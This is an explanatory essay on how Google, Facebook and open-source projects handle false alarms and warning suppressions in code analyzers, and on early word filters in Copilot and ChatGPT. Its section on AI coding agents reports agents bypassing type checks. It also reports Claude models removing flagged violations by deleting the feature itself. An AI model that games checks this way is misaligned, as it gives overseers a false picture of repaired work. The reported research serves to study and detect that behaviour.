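Google lets a check stop the build only if it never stops correct code. The problem it reports must also be easy to understand and fix, and must concern correctness, not style. Google doesn't use compiler warnings, which let the build continue, because its engineers repeatedly found that developers ignored them. If a check doesn't meet the requirements for an error, Google moves it to code review or removes it.

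Before a check becomes an error, the people who wrote it have to fix every existing case, or it would break builds that worked the day before. They run the check over the entire codebase and generate a correction for each case. A program then splits the corrections into small changes and sends them to the teams that own the code. Once the teams have approved them all, the check becomes an error.

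One check that went through this process concerns a line that mixes a 64-bit number `f` into a hash, a short value computed from data:

```
result = 31 * result + (int) (f ^ (f >>> 32));
```

The expression `f >>> 32` shifts the bits of `f` 32 places to the right, and `^` combines the result with the original. If somebody later changes `f` to a 32-bit number, the code still compiles, but in Java the shift no longer does anything. Combining `f` with itself always gives zero, so `f` has no effect on the hash. Google's engineers found and fixed 31 cases of this bug while making the check an error.

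Someone else had already done most of the clean-up work, and few developers minded it. Of the developers surveyed after receiving such a correction, 57% were happy to have it, 41% were neutral and 2% responded negatively.

The ban on false alarms matters more once the old cases have been cleared out, because the only real cases left to catch are the new ones that developers write, which may be rare. If a check also occasionally stops correct code, nearly all the code it stops could soon be correct. Chou gives a similar example of an analyzer whose precision fell as developers fixed bugs.

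The classifiers behind enforced blocks on AI systems make mistakes, so they would not qualify for the top row of the table. Their developers also can't clear out the existing cases first, because a chatbot's next answer doesn't exist yet. These developers accept false alarms because they consider the harm from a miss much greater, a judgment that Google's rules leave little room for. Google makes an exception for some security checks. According to its book chapter, people may tolerate far more false alarms when a check looks for critical problems, and specialist teams review some of these results themselves without showing them to other developers.

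Code review suits less certain checks because authors already expect criticism and decide which of it to accept. Before a new check appears there, its developers run it on existing code and judge a sample of the warnings by hand. By default, most warnings appear only on lines the author has just changed. The author can decline a warning, but the reviewer sees that and can click "Please fix" to demand a correction. Reviewers typically withhold approval until the author has dealt with all their comments, so an advisory warning can become compulsory when a reviewer agrees with it.

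Some noisy checks are valuable to particular teams. One warns about changes to a data format that would make old stored data unreadable, which matters only to projects that store such data. Google lets projects, but not individual developers, switch on these checks. If one developer removed every unused import while a teammate had hidden the warning, the teammate would keep adding them back. In January 2018, about 70 optional checks were available, and 2,500 projects had enabled at least one.

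Individual settings also kept Google from learning about faults in its checkers. Early in Tricorder's development, developers could hide the results of particular style checkers, and nobody reported the faults to the people who could fix them. When Google removed the option, complaints arrived immediately, and the engineers asked people what was annoying them. They learned that the C++ checker had also been running on files in another language, Objective-C, where its results were useless. The checker for HTML, the language of web pages, was almost always wrong, and the people who wrote HTML had typically hidden it. Google fixed the C++ checker and switched off the HTML one.

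Some teams even asked for checks that would block a change, usually highly specific checks of their own that produced no false alarms. These developers evidently did not object to being blocked as long as the check was right and they had chosen it.

### The "Not useful" button and the 10% limit

Each Tricorder warning carries a "Not useful" button, which also lets the developer file a complaint with the analyzer's authors. Sadowski and colleagues calculate a rate from the clicks:

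not-useful rate = "Not useful" / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix")

An author clicks "Apply fix" to accept an automatic correction. In the 2015 account, a rate of 10% put an analyzer on probation, and the Tricorder team might switch it off at once if its rate exceeded 25%. By 2018 the team was disabling analyzers above 10% until their authors improved them, though it rarely had to disable one permanently. One analyzer, which checks the documentation inside Java code, had improved enough to come off probation when a new bug sharply raised its rate in mid-2014. Its author used the complaints and click records to trace the bug, and released a fix nine weeks after the jump.

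As of January 2018, each day reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, authors applied about 3,000 automatic fixes, and "Not useful" received 250 clicks. By the formula, the rate is about 3%. Without the automatic fixes it would be 4.8%, close to the "just below 5%" that Google's book chapter gives as Tricorder's overall effective false positive rate, so the published figure may also come from clicks.

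If so, it is much lower than the definition implies. A developer who sees a warning and silently moves on has taken no positive action, so the warning is an effective false positive, but the formula doesn't count it. Developers usually don't respond. In 2014 Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 findings a day and received 764 clicks on "Please fix" or "Not useful". Most of the findings were on unchanged lines and stayed hidden, and Google couldn't measure how many of the rest anyone had looked at. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are an imperfect measure and that "Not useful" may record only how strongly a developer feels. They still found the measure a good signal of annoyance, which a team needs to know about to keep people from giving up on a tool.

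No experiment supports the 10% limit. Caitlin Sadowski, the first author of *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, originally chose the number "somewhat arbitrarily", according to a footnote in the paper. The footnote adds that the limit seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies. The 2015 paper names Coverity as one of them, but Bessey and colleagues had given Coverity's target as below 20%. Coverity may have tightened its standard in between. Even a matching cutoff would lend little support to the 10% limit if Coverity was counting wrong warnings while Google was counting unwelcome ones.

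### Checkers built on language models

Google has since added tools that use language models, and their results show that users' clicks and actions can differ widely. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, which comments on code that departs from Google's written guidelines. Many of these guidelines, such as those on writing clear comments, are too imprecise for an ordinary analyzer to check. Google trained the model on past reviews in which a human had linked to a guideline. About 3,000 volunteers began using AutoCommenter in July 2022, and all of Google's developers had it by October 2023.

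Within days the volunteers filed a large number of complaints, many about a single guideline on Python imports. The guideline had changed in early 2022, but the model had learned the old version from earlier reviews. Retraining would have taken too long, so the team suppressed the outdated comments with a filter on the model's output.

After several months, only about 54% of the comments that received feedback were rated positively. The team asked 15 developers from other teams to rate about 370 of these comments without seeing the original verdicts. They found 60% useful, so the volunteers who gave the original feedback had evidently not been unusually harsh. Some of the rejected comments were wrong. Others were correct but trivial, such as a complaint about a missing full stop, and some cited a page of guidance so long that the author couldn't tell which part applied. The team suppressed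 comments on 22 guidelines and rewrote the summaries for the guidelines that came up most often, which raised positive feedback to the team's target of 80%.

That target allows one negative verdict in five, twice the share that Tricorder's rule permits. Developers acted on fewer comments than they approved of. In an analysis of 6,000 cases, half the comments no longer applied to the final code, and a manual check of 40 of those suggested that the code's author had resolved the problem in about 80% of them. Vijayvergiya and colleagues therefore estimate that developers resolve about 40% of all comments. By the original definition, roughly 60% would be effective false positives, even though the tool has 80% approval. Open-source projects fixed a similar share of Coverity warnings, a median of 36.7%, so developers may keep a tool they approve of without acting on most of its warnings.

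Google accepts even more mistakes when they are easy to dismiss. Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML* describes a model that reads a human reviewer's comment and proposes an edit to satisfy it. The designers aimed for a precision of only 50%, and code authors applied 40% to 50% of the edits they previewed. Code authors have to deal with the reviewer's comment anyway, so a bad suggestion adds only a glance to their work. The designers still used "not helpful" clicks to find and filter out recurring mistakes, which left fewer suggestions but raised the share that code authors accepted. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* reports that developers address more than 8% of review comments with AI assistance.

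The 10% limit was still in use in 2026, though as a "general guideline". *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) counts 370 tools that post findings in code review, up from about 30 analyzers in the 2015 account. The paper's own tool, Auto-Diagnose, uses a Gemini model to read the records of a failed test and explain the failure. It has run on test failures across the company since May 2025. Three experts judged its explanation accurate in 64 of 71 cases, and 5.8% of the feedback from users was "Not helpful", which is below the limit.

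Developers still objected quickly when Auto-Diagnose gave them nothing useful. About 20 times, a fault elsewhere prevented the test system from saving its records, so the tool reported that it needed more information. One developer asked in an interview why it didn't already have those records. Ziftci and colleagues observed that people are highly sensitive to unhelpful findings that appear in their work unrequested.

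The 5.8% also depends on whose clicks are counted. Of the 517 responses, 436 were "Please fix" clicks from reviewers, who were asking somebody else to act. The developers who wrote the code, and had to do the work, clicked "Helpful" 51 times and "Not helpful" 30 times, so 37% of their responses were negative. Ziftci and colleagues suggest that people are readier to report a bad experience than a good one, which would make the developers' responses too negative. But the same bias presumably affects the other tools, and Auto-Diagnose ranked 14th best of the 370 when only the developers' responses were counted.

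## Facebook: the same warnings at two moments

In 2014 a small team at Facebook changed the timing of warnings from Infer, a code analyzer, and the share that developers fixed rose from almost none to more than 70%. Infer came from a startup that Facebook had bought the year before. In Facebook's phone apps it looked mainly for null pointer errors, where a program tries to use an object that isn't there and usually crashes, and for leaks, where a program doesn't release memory or another resource. Facebook can correct its website within hours, but a corrected app helps only people who install the update, so the company had good reason to catch these bugs before release.

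### From a nightly list to code review

At first, Infer ran once a night over all of Facebook's Android code and produced a list of issues. The team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers they thought best able to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, which would have met Coverity's target. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the developers acted on almost none of the assigned issues.

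The team then had Infer check each code change when a developer submitted it for review, and the fix rate passed 70%. O'Hearn, one of Infer's creators, dates both results to 2014 in the talk *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* (2023). When Facebook published Infer's source code in 2015, it reported a recent fix rate of around 80%.

A full Infer analysis could take more than four hours, but the team wanted comments to appear within about ten minutes. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues explain in *Moving Fast with Software Verification* that Infer saved the results of each nightly run. When a change came in, it analyzed only the functions that the change touched and those that depended on them. It posted comments on the affected lines, in the tool where colleagues were already discussing the change. It normally left out issues that predated the change, even if the change had moved them to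 a different line.

### Switching attention and finding the right person

The result surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's developers, who gave two explanations. One was the effort of switching attention. A developer who gets a warning about unrelated code has to stop working on the current problem, work out what the other code does, and later return to the original problem. During code review, the author is already thinking about the change and expects to discuss it. This advantage is short-lived, and the team thought a comment that took an hour or more might come too late to be useful.

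The other explanation was relevance. It can be hard to find the right person to fix a bug in old code, because whoever caused it may have left the company, and even a developer who knows the code may never have worked on the part the warning concerns. But when a change introduces a bug, the person who made the change is usually the right one to tell.

Both explanations fit the rule that a flag is worth checking if its precision times the loss avoided exceeds the effort of checking. Suppose 80% of warnings are right, and a developer expects fixing a real bug to save 20 minutes later. Checking a warning is then worthwhile if it takes less than 16 minutes. A warning that takes five minutes to check during review is worth checking, but not if switching to unfamiliar code increases that time to half an hour.

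### How much of the rise was due to timing

Infer's first deployment shows that a low share of false alarms isn't enough to get bugs fixed. If the team's estimate was right, at least 16 of the issues they assigned were real, and developers fixed almost none of them. The sample was small, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference. If developers had a 70% chance of fixing each of 20 issues, the probability that they would fix at most one is about 1 in 600 million.

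It is harder to say how much of the rise was due to timing, because several things changed at once in this before-and-after comparison. The analysis was the same, but the nightly list covered bugs already in the code, which were probably milder because of the survivor effect that Google's engineers described. As in Chou's example, earlier fixes may also have left the list less precise than the team believed. In code review, the warnings went to the engineers who wrote the code, and a colleague could see whether they responded.

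Infer was also changing in response to feedback. Calcagno and colleagues say developers responded weakly to long lists of bugs because switching attention takes effort, "amongst other reasons". The team could have isolated the effect of timing by holding back a random half of the review comments and sending them to the same developers a week later.

*Compositional Static Callgraph Reachability Analysis for WhatsApp Android App Health* (Hajdu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent comparison from Meta, Facebook's parent company. It describes an Infer check that was used on both old and new code in WhatsApp's Android app. The check looks for places where code that must be fast, such as the response to a screen tap, can end up calling something slow, such as a file operation. Over three months, developers fixed 92 of the 174 issues (53%) it reported on code changes. Engineers also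 filed 59 tasks for issues in old code, and developers had fixed seven of those (12%) when the paper was written.

The engineers had chosen these old issues because they seemed likely to have a large effect on performance, so the low fix rate probably doesn't mean the bugs were trivial. One of the seven fixes made chats load 1.25% faster worldwide. But old performance problems may take more work to fix than new ones, and the code's owners may have fixed more of them later.

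The WhatsApp team also had to reduce the number of warnings. An early version of the check reported about 12,500 issues in the existing code. Most were technically correct, but the team considered the number overwhelming even if all were real. Removing overlapping reports could cut it to about 1,100, but the team chose a less aggressive method that left about 1,600 because it let developers fix problems in or near code they owned, which they are usually more confident about changing.

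### Correct warnings that developers still don't fix

Developers leave some correct warnings unfixed even during code review. *RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) describes a part of Infer that finds data races, in which two parts of a program access the same data at once and at least one changes it. Developers fixed 50% of its warnings before committing the change. Some of the other warnings were correct, but the developer fixed the bug in a later change, or the cause was in someone else's code.

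To estimate how much such reasons lower the fix rate, Blackshear and colleagues looked at a check for values that a C++ program stores but never uses. In theory this check produces no false alarms, yet developers fixed only 70% of its warnings in the same change, so the other 30% must have gone unfixed for other reasons. Developers left 50% of RacerD's warnings unfixed, and subtracting 30 points leaves about 20% that might be false alarms. Samples of the ignored warnings suggested a similar figure. The subtraction is rough. If developers fixed 70% of correct warnings and no false ones, a 50% fix rate would mean that about 29% were false. Blackshear and colleagues don't claim to know the true figure, because sometimes neither the author nor the reviewer could tell whether a warning was right, even after hours of inspection.

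A check with no false alarms could therefore far exceed Google's 10% limit if Google counted every warning that developers didn't fix immediately. A low fix rate also doesn't mean that developers dislike a check. Coverity had left out checks for concurrency errors, which include data races, because its customers had trouble understanding them. But Facebook engineers who were about to make part of the Android app run several tasks at once wanted help with these errors, and asked for RacerD before it was ready. Facebook's developers said they appreciated the warnings because such bugs are hard to track down.

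Even so, developers could misread a warning. The RacerD team received one report that the tool had missed a newly introduced bug, but RacerD had flagged the bug during review and somebody had misunderstood the warning.

### Zoncolan sends its noisier warnings to specialists

Facebook's security analyzer, Zoncolan, checks more than 100 million lines of the company's web code. It traces data from places where an outsider can control it to places where it could do damage. In one example, the code built a form's web address from an unchecked username. An attacker could replace the name with part of another address and make the form delete a user's account.

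Most developers who might receive such a warning are not security experts, so Facebook decides who sees it partly by how reliable that type of warning is. When Zoncolan scans the whole codebase, security engineers can see every warning, including the types that are most often false. If a warning is false, they explain why to Zoncolan's developers, who try to make the analysis more precise. After extensive testing, Facebook may also turn on a type of warning for new code changes. The security engineer on call then checks the warnings and can block a change. Only the most reliable types go straight to the code's author, with an explanation of how an attacker could exploit the bug. In 2019, about a third of Zoncolan's warning types were turned on for code changes.

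Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) shows where the warnings were sent for more than 1,100 security issues that the tool helped find in 2018, all of which needed immediate action.

| Who received the warning | Usual timing | Share of issues |
|---|---|---|
| The code's author | Before the change went in | 46% |
| The security engineer on call | Before the change went in | 33% |
| Other security engineers | After the change went in | 21% |

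People acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's findings. The tool detected 43.3% of Facebook's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outside researchers. In one six-month period, it caught 211 severe bugs in code changes and 122 in scans of the whole codebase. Facebook knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but missed, and there may have been others.

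Facebook later extended this approach. Facebook (2021) reports that Zoncolan blocked developers from committing code that it flagged with high confidence as insecure. A similar tool for Python sent its findings to developers or security engineers, depending on the type of issue and how noisy the warnings were. In the first half of 2021, automated tools helped detect more than half of the security bugs Facebook found.

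### Why specialists can accept more false alarms

Facebook accepts more false alarms in security checks because a missed vulnerability can do so much damage. Sending the doubtful warnings to security engineers also reduces the burden of false alarms. Looking for vulnerabilities is their job, so an alert interrupts them less, and they can probably dismiss a false one faster than an ordinary developer could. If half the alerts are false, and checking each one takes a security engineer five minutes and an ordinary developer 30, then finding a real vulnerability takes the engineer an average of ten minutes and the developer an hour.

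Security engineers also have more reason to care about a correct alert than the Coverity customers who left crashes to somebody else, because preventing break-ins is their job.

Facebook's figures don't show how many false alarms its specialists will tolerate. If people acted only on real bugs, an 80% action rate would mean that no more than 20% of the findings were false, which is about what Coverity aimed for. But the rate combines warnings sent to code authors with those sent to specialists, so the noisiest types could have had a much lower action rate. In scans of the whole codebase, an action could also mean that a security engineer had asked a product team to fix the bug, whether or not the team did. Specialists' time is also limited, which is one reason Facebook keeps the noisier types out of the on-call engineer's queue.

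### Choosing when and to whom an output filter sends a flag

Companies with output filters can also change when a flag appears, who receives it and how much work it takes to respond. If people ignore a filter's warnings, the company should find out how often the warnings are wrong, whether they arrive too late and whether they require something the user can't easily do. Better timing won't make up for bad warnings, though. Google's third attempt with FindBugs also showed warnings during code review, but it failed because developers stopped trusting the results.

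Sending doubtful flags to specialists is harder with a chatbot. A code change can wait for a security engineer's review, but a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds, so the filter has to allow or block it before anyone can check the flag. A specialist who reviews the flag later can help correct a recurring mistake, but by then the user may have reworded the request or gone to another model.

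## Comments that silence warnings in open-source code

Developers can often suppress a warning they don't want by adding a comment to the code. Almost half of the Microsoft developers whom Christakis and Bird surveyed said they suppressed warnings. Unlike ignoring a warning, suppressing it this way leaves a trace in the file, so researchers can count the comments in open-source projects, date them and see what they cover.

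### What a suppression covers

Pylint, a popular analyzer for Python, has about 450 kinds of warning, from naming style to likely crashes. One kind concerns names that begin with an underscore, which by convention are internal to the component that defines them:

```
entries = client._cache  # pylint: disable=protected-access
```

Pylint would normally warn about this line because code that relies on another component's internals can break when that component changes. But there may be a good reason for a test to use those internals, and the comment after the `#` silences this one kind of warning on this line only.

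The same comment on a line of its own at the top of a file silences that kind of warning throughout the file. To silence it across the whole project, a developer adds a line to Pylint's configuration file:

```
disable=protected-access
```

The automatic repair tool in *CodeCureAgent* (2025) uses the comment `//NOSONAR`, which applies to a single line but silences every type of warning on it.

### How common suppressions are

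*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 46 popular open-source Python projects that use Pylint and found 7,357 comments that suppress warnings in 6.7 million lines of code, or about 1.1 per thousand lines. One project, Salt, had 3,200 of these comments, and 14 projects had none. Those 14 may still have turned some warnings off, because 26 of the 46 projects filter warnings in configuration files, which the researchers didn't count.

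About 35% of the suppressions concerned conventions such as naming and code style. Another 18% concerned code that catches every kind of error when it should perhaps catch only specific ones. About 10% concerned possible runtime errors and other bugs, and 0.5% concerned security.

Suppressions look rarer in Java. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) studied 1,425 open-source projects whose build files mention the bug-finding tool FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs. Developers can silence these tools with an annotation in the code or a rule in a filter file. The study found filter files with suppressions in 168 projects and annotations in 91, including 20 projects that used both, so only about one project in six suppressed any warnings. Developers on the other projects may have fixed their warnings, ignored them or stopped running the tool.

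Most of the Java suppressions were fairly narrow. Even in filter files, where a developer can easily silence a warning everywhere, only about 12% of the entries covered a whole project. Entries for a single class or method were far more common.

### Why developers silence warnings

Hu and colleagues studied why developers had silenced 206 warnings in the Python projects. They read commit messages and discussions, inferred a reason from the code where nobody had given one, and wrote to 35 developers, 11 of whom replied.

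| Reason for silencing the warning | Warnings |
|---|---|
| The developer agreed with the warning but chose not to change the code | 100 |
| The warning was a false alarm | 63 |
| The warning was correct, but its message was misleading | 12 |
| The warning was correct, but concerned someone else's code | 9 |
| Unknown | 22 |

In 73 of the 100 cases in the first row, the developers preferred their own coding conventions. In another 26, they thought the fix wasn't worth the work. Hu and colleagues name false alarms as the most common reason overall, but their total includes student projects in Java and JavaScript, where a flaw in one analyzer's parser caused 51 false alarms. The Python figures are a better guide to what working developers do.

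Liargkovas and colleagues found fewer false positives, but they used the term narrowly, for cases where the tool had misidentified its own pattern. They read the code behind samples of 368 filter entries and 340 annotations, and judged only 5% and 4% of them to be false positives. They classed another 68% of the filter entries and 61% of the annotations as "unactionable", meaning that the code matched the tool's description of a problem but needed no change, perhaps because it was test code, a program had generated it, or the tool had made a wrong assumption about it. If a false alarm is any flag on harmless code, most of these warnings count too, and the share of false alarms could be as high as about 70%.

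The remaining 27% of filter entries and 34% of annotations silenced correct warnings that developers had put off dealing with. The researchers considered the problem easy to fix in 28% of the annotations.

Both teams mostly inferred motives after the fact, so they could not tell whether a developer had examined a warning before silencing it. *Designing UIs for Static Analysis Tools*, by Tiganov, Nguyen Quang Do and Ali, describes an earlier survey of 87 developers at Software AG, which suggests that many don't examine warnings first. To save time, 44% of the participants marked warnings as false positives according to their type, without investigating further. Some also ignored or suppressed warnings whose descriptions they didn't understand.

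Dismissing warnings by type can be sensible. Software AG's engineers had learned which library calls the analyzer handled badly, and they dismissed warnings that involved those calls. But experience with a type of warning can mislead. If one in ten warnings of a type is right, a developer who checks 20 of them has a 12% chance of finding only false alarms. That developer may then dismiss the whole type and stop checking the warnings that would reveal the mistake.

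### Old suppressions accumulate

Hu and colleagues tracked suppressions through the version histories of ten of the Python projects. The number of suppressions generally rose. In Buildbot, it went from zero to 157. The study doesn't report suppressions per line over time, so part of the growth may reflect growing codebases.

The number of suppressions usually jumped when developers made a concentrated effort to deal with warnings, fixing some and silencing the rest. DVC's developers, for example, added 55 suppressions in a single commit (a recorded set of changes). A jump can thus be a sign that developers are paying more attention to the analyzer. Large drops often had little to do with the warnings. DGL lost 300 suppressions when its developers deleted 199 files.

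Developers who removed a suppression usually did so fairly soon, and suppressions that survived about a year tended to stay. Some added to the project YAPF in April 2015 were still there in August 2023. Of 23 commits that removed suppressions, nine did so incidentally during a larger change, and only five did so because the developers had fixed the underlying problem.

Of the 1,873 suppressions in the latest versions of the ten projects, 952 (50.8%) silenced no warning. This can happen when someone fixes the code but leaves the comment in place, or when the analyzer changes. For example, Pylint's developers renamed the warning about catching every kind of error, and 99 of the useless comments still used the old name.

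The share of useless suppressions varied widely between projects, from 3 of 104 in Kedro to 136 of 138 in YAPF. Hu and colleagues chose projects with at least 30 suppressions, so the share could differ in projects with fewer. Pylint can report useless suppressions, but this option is off by default.

### Suppressions that hide later warnings

A useless suppression comment is mostly clutter, but other suppressions can silence warnings that didn't exist when the developer wrote them. Hu and colleagues looked for suppressions that covered more warnings after a change to the file than before. In 1,537 suppression histories, they confirmed 59 such cases (about 4%), which together hid at least 184 new warnings. The method undercounts because it misses a new warning that appears at the same time as an old one disappears.

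| Scope of the suppression | In the latest versions | Silencing nothing | Cases of hiding new warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1,027 | 473 (46%) | 4 |
| Block | 674 | 409 (61%) | 18 |
| Function | 61 | 29 (48%) | 1 |
| Class | 7 | 3 (43%) | 2 |
| File | 104 | 38 (37%) | 34 |

Suppressions that covered a whole file made up less than 6% of the suppressions in the latest versions but 34 of the 59 cases. The last column covers the projects' histories, so it may include suppressions that developers later removed. In one test file, a comment on line 15 silenced three warnings about the use of an internal name. Developers later added code that used a different internal name, and the comment silenced 56 more warnings, all at least 264 lines further down.

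The person who added the new code often had no reason to know about the comment. In 36 of the 59 cases, different people made the edit that added the comment and the later edit that caused it to hide more warnings. The average time between the two edits was about 231 days, and the longest was about four years.

Six of the suppressions were useless for a time but later hid warnings. One was a comment on a method in a small web server. When a developer replaced the library class the server was built on, the method triggered a new warning, and the old comment hid it.

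Hu and colleagues don't show that any of the hidden warnings concerned a serious fault. An invented example shows how one could. A developer writes a function that passes a command to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. Bandit, a security analyzer for Python, warns about such functions because anyone who controls the text of the command may be able to run commands of their own. But the only code that uses the function passes a fixed text, which lists folders by size. The developer therefore silences this one check on this one line:

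```
# tools.py
def run_report(cmd):
    return subprocess.run(cmd, shell=True)  # nosec B602

# admin.py, written at the same time
run_report("du -s /srv/data/* | sort -n")

# web.py, written a year later
run_report("du -s " + folder)
```

Suppressing the warning is justified as long as every command is fixed text. A year later, a colleague adds a web page where visitors can type the name of a folder and see its size. A visitor can now type text that the shell treats as a second command, so the warning on the old line has become correct. Bandit still detects the line on every run, but the comment silences the warning. The colleague's change doesn't touch `tools.py`, so a reviewer who reads only the changed lines won't see the comment.

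The developer who wrote the comment made no mistake and could hardly have made the exception narrower. But the exception depended on a fact about the rest of the program, and nothing in the code would alert anyone when that fact changed. Standing permissions in Claude Code carry a similar risk, because a user who approves a type of command once may not see how the agent uses it later.

Hu and colleagues' method would miss a real case of this kind because the comment silences exactly one warning both before and after the change. A report of useless suppressions would also miss it, since the comment still silences a warning. A written reason, such as "all commands are fixed texts", would at least give a later reader something to check, and SpotBugs annotations have a field for one. Hu and colleagues also suggest that tools show suppressed warnings again after a certain time so that developers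 can reconsider them.

### How many silenced warnings were real faults

A suppression is justified if the code is harmless, or if fixing the fault would take more work than it is worth. It is harmful if it hides a fault that the developers would have fixed if they had known about it. Even a careful decision can be harmful, as when the developer in the example concealed a vulnerability, and a developer who dismisses a warning without reading it may happen to be right.

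Neither study of open-source code measured how many suppressions were harmful. Hu and colleagues counted 767 suppressions of warnings about possible runtime errors and other bugs and 39 of warnings about security, but these categories describe what a check looks for and don't establish that the fault was there. The 27–34% of Java suppressions that covered correct warnings are better evidence, but a correct warning may concern only poor style, and the researchers sorted these cases by how hard they would be to fix, not by how much damage they could do.

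Researchers could get better evidence from version histories by checking how often developers later fixed a bug on a line with a suppressed warning, and comparing that rate with the rate for similar lines where the warning stayed visible. This method would still miss faults that nobody has discovered.

### Suppression by AI coding agents

Like a human developer, a coding agent whose code must pass an analyzer can either fix the fault or silence the warning. Common comments for silencing warnings include `noqa` in Python, `ts-ignore` in TypeScript and `eslint-disable` in JavaScript. No published study appears to have compared how often agents and human developers add them.

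The closest comparison between coding agents and humans concerns a different way of avoiding a check. TypeScript's compiler checks that a program uses each value according to its type, such as number or text, but declaring the type as `any` largely turns off the check for that value. Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared 545 pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents with 269 by humans. On average, agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request and humans 0.24 times. Agents also used more assertions that bypass type checks.

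The ninefold difference probably overstates how differently agents and humans behave. The effect size that Lee and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 6, so a few pull requests with many additions probably account for much of the average. The counts are per pull request, not per line, and agents used more type features of every kind, including the useful ones. The two groups may also have been doing different work. GitHub Copilot's agent removed `any` more often than it added it. The data are from 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

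Newer models can still get rid of a warning without fixing the fault. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests and had Claude models repair them. The models worked from the reports of a commercial checker made by Wynter's company. In some runs, the agent removed the violation by deleting a file the pull request had added, along with the feature in it.

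| Model | Runs with a deleted feature, no feedback on deletions | Runs with a deleted feature, feedback on deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

The counts include a few runs in which the agent emptied a file or undid a renaming. The agents could not switch the rules off because they could not edit the project's rule files. The experiment had no human participants, and deleting a feature differs from adding a comment. But the experiment shows that a count of remaining warnings is a poor measure of an agent's repairs. Wynter found that the deletions largely stopped once the checker reported them to the agent.

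Some agents suppress warnings by design. The agents in *AgenticTyper* (2026) add type information to old JavaScript programs. When they can't resolve an error without changing what the program does, they insert the comment `@ts-expect-error`. If the error looks like a real bug, they also mark it for human review. Unlike most suppressions, this comment causes the TypeScript compiler to report an error when it no longer silences anything. The agent in *CodeCureAgent* first checks whether a warning is correct, then fixes the code or suppresses the warning.

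In the second design, the agent may dismiss a real fault as a false alarm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a test on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. Every language model tested dismissed some of the real bugs when it had the final say. In another setup, the models gathered the relevant code and prepared it for a conventional analyzer, which made the decision. This kept all 40 bugs and removed between 78 and 102 of the false alarms, depending on the model. The share of remaining warnings that were real bugs rose from 20% to between 33% and 41%.

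Some programmers have restricted suppression itself. Dan Abramov recalls a rule at Facebook that flagged any attempt to suppress certain other rules, and says it was very useful. The documentation of thai-lint's *lazy ignores linter* recommends recording a justification for every suppression, partly so that AI assistants can't silently bypass checks. But an assistant that can write a suppression comment can also write a plausible justification, so this adds little protection unless a person reads the justifications.

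## Word lists on AI output: GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT

The 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, contained a list of blocked words and made no suggestion where one of them came up. Users could not silence this filter with a comment, as developers can when they disagree with a static analyzer. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off its answers at a handful of personal names. Both episodes are over, and later accounts describe different filters on both products. But the early filters were so simple that outsiders could work out roughly what they did and why they went wrong.

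### Copilot's 1,170 blocked words

GitHub stored the list as hashes, short codes that a program computes from each word. A hash is hard to turn back into a word, but anyone can compute the hashes of likely words and look for matches. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, reconstructed the list. According to NYU's *Banned*, it had 1,170 entries, including "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" as well as offensive terms. Copilot checked both the user's text and its own suggestions against the list.

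Dolan-Gavitt called the filter "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. A developer who types "Palestine" into a table of countries isn't harmed by seeing the word again. But if Copilot had added an offensive remark, the developer could have posted a screenshot and embarrassed GitHub. The filter protected the company from that, but developers had to put up with its false alarms.

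Copilot showed no message when the filter blocked a suggestion, so to the developer it looked the same as a lost connection or a model that had produced nothing. The GitHub bug report *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects* says that Copilot stopped at words such as "gender" and "sex", and calls this a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented. One commenter worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary database fields, and blamed the banned words on an American bias. Another suggested changing the names in the code. A third objected to mixing technology with ideologies.

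The blog post *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?* describes a small test that used Copilot to write short functions, each looking up one figure in a table on Canadian cities. Copilot wrote the functions for population, age, income and university education. For the percentage of immigrants, it stopped at three places, each just before the word "immigrant", and it did the same with "transgender". To check whether Copilot had just seen fewer examples of such statistics, the author tried a function for the percentage of data scientists, which is surely a rarer statistic, and Copilot wrote it at once.

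Copilot wrote the other functions even though the table already contained the words "immigrant" and "transgender", so in this test the filter probably reacted only to words that Copilot was about to write. The author couldn't confirm that a filter was responsible, but a word filter fits the pattern well. The author could get past it in a few seconds by typing the missing word.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

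ChatGPT's users had more trouble continuing. They discovered over a weekend at the end of November 2024 that the chatbot would not write "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that it displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, even if the name came up in the middle of a conversation. Shibu (2024), in *There Are Certain Words That Will Break ChatGPT. I Tried Them*, found that the only option left was to regenerate the answer, which produced the same error. Users had to open a new chat. They soon found five more names that did the same: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

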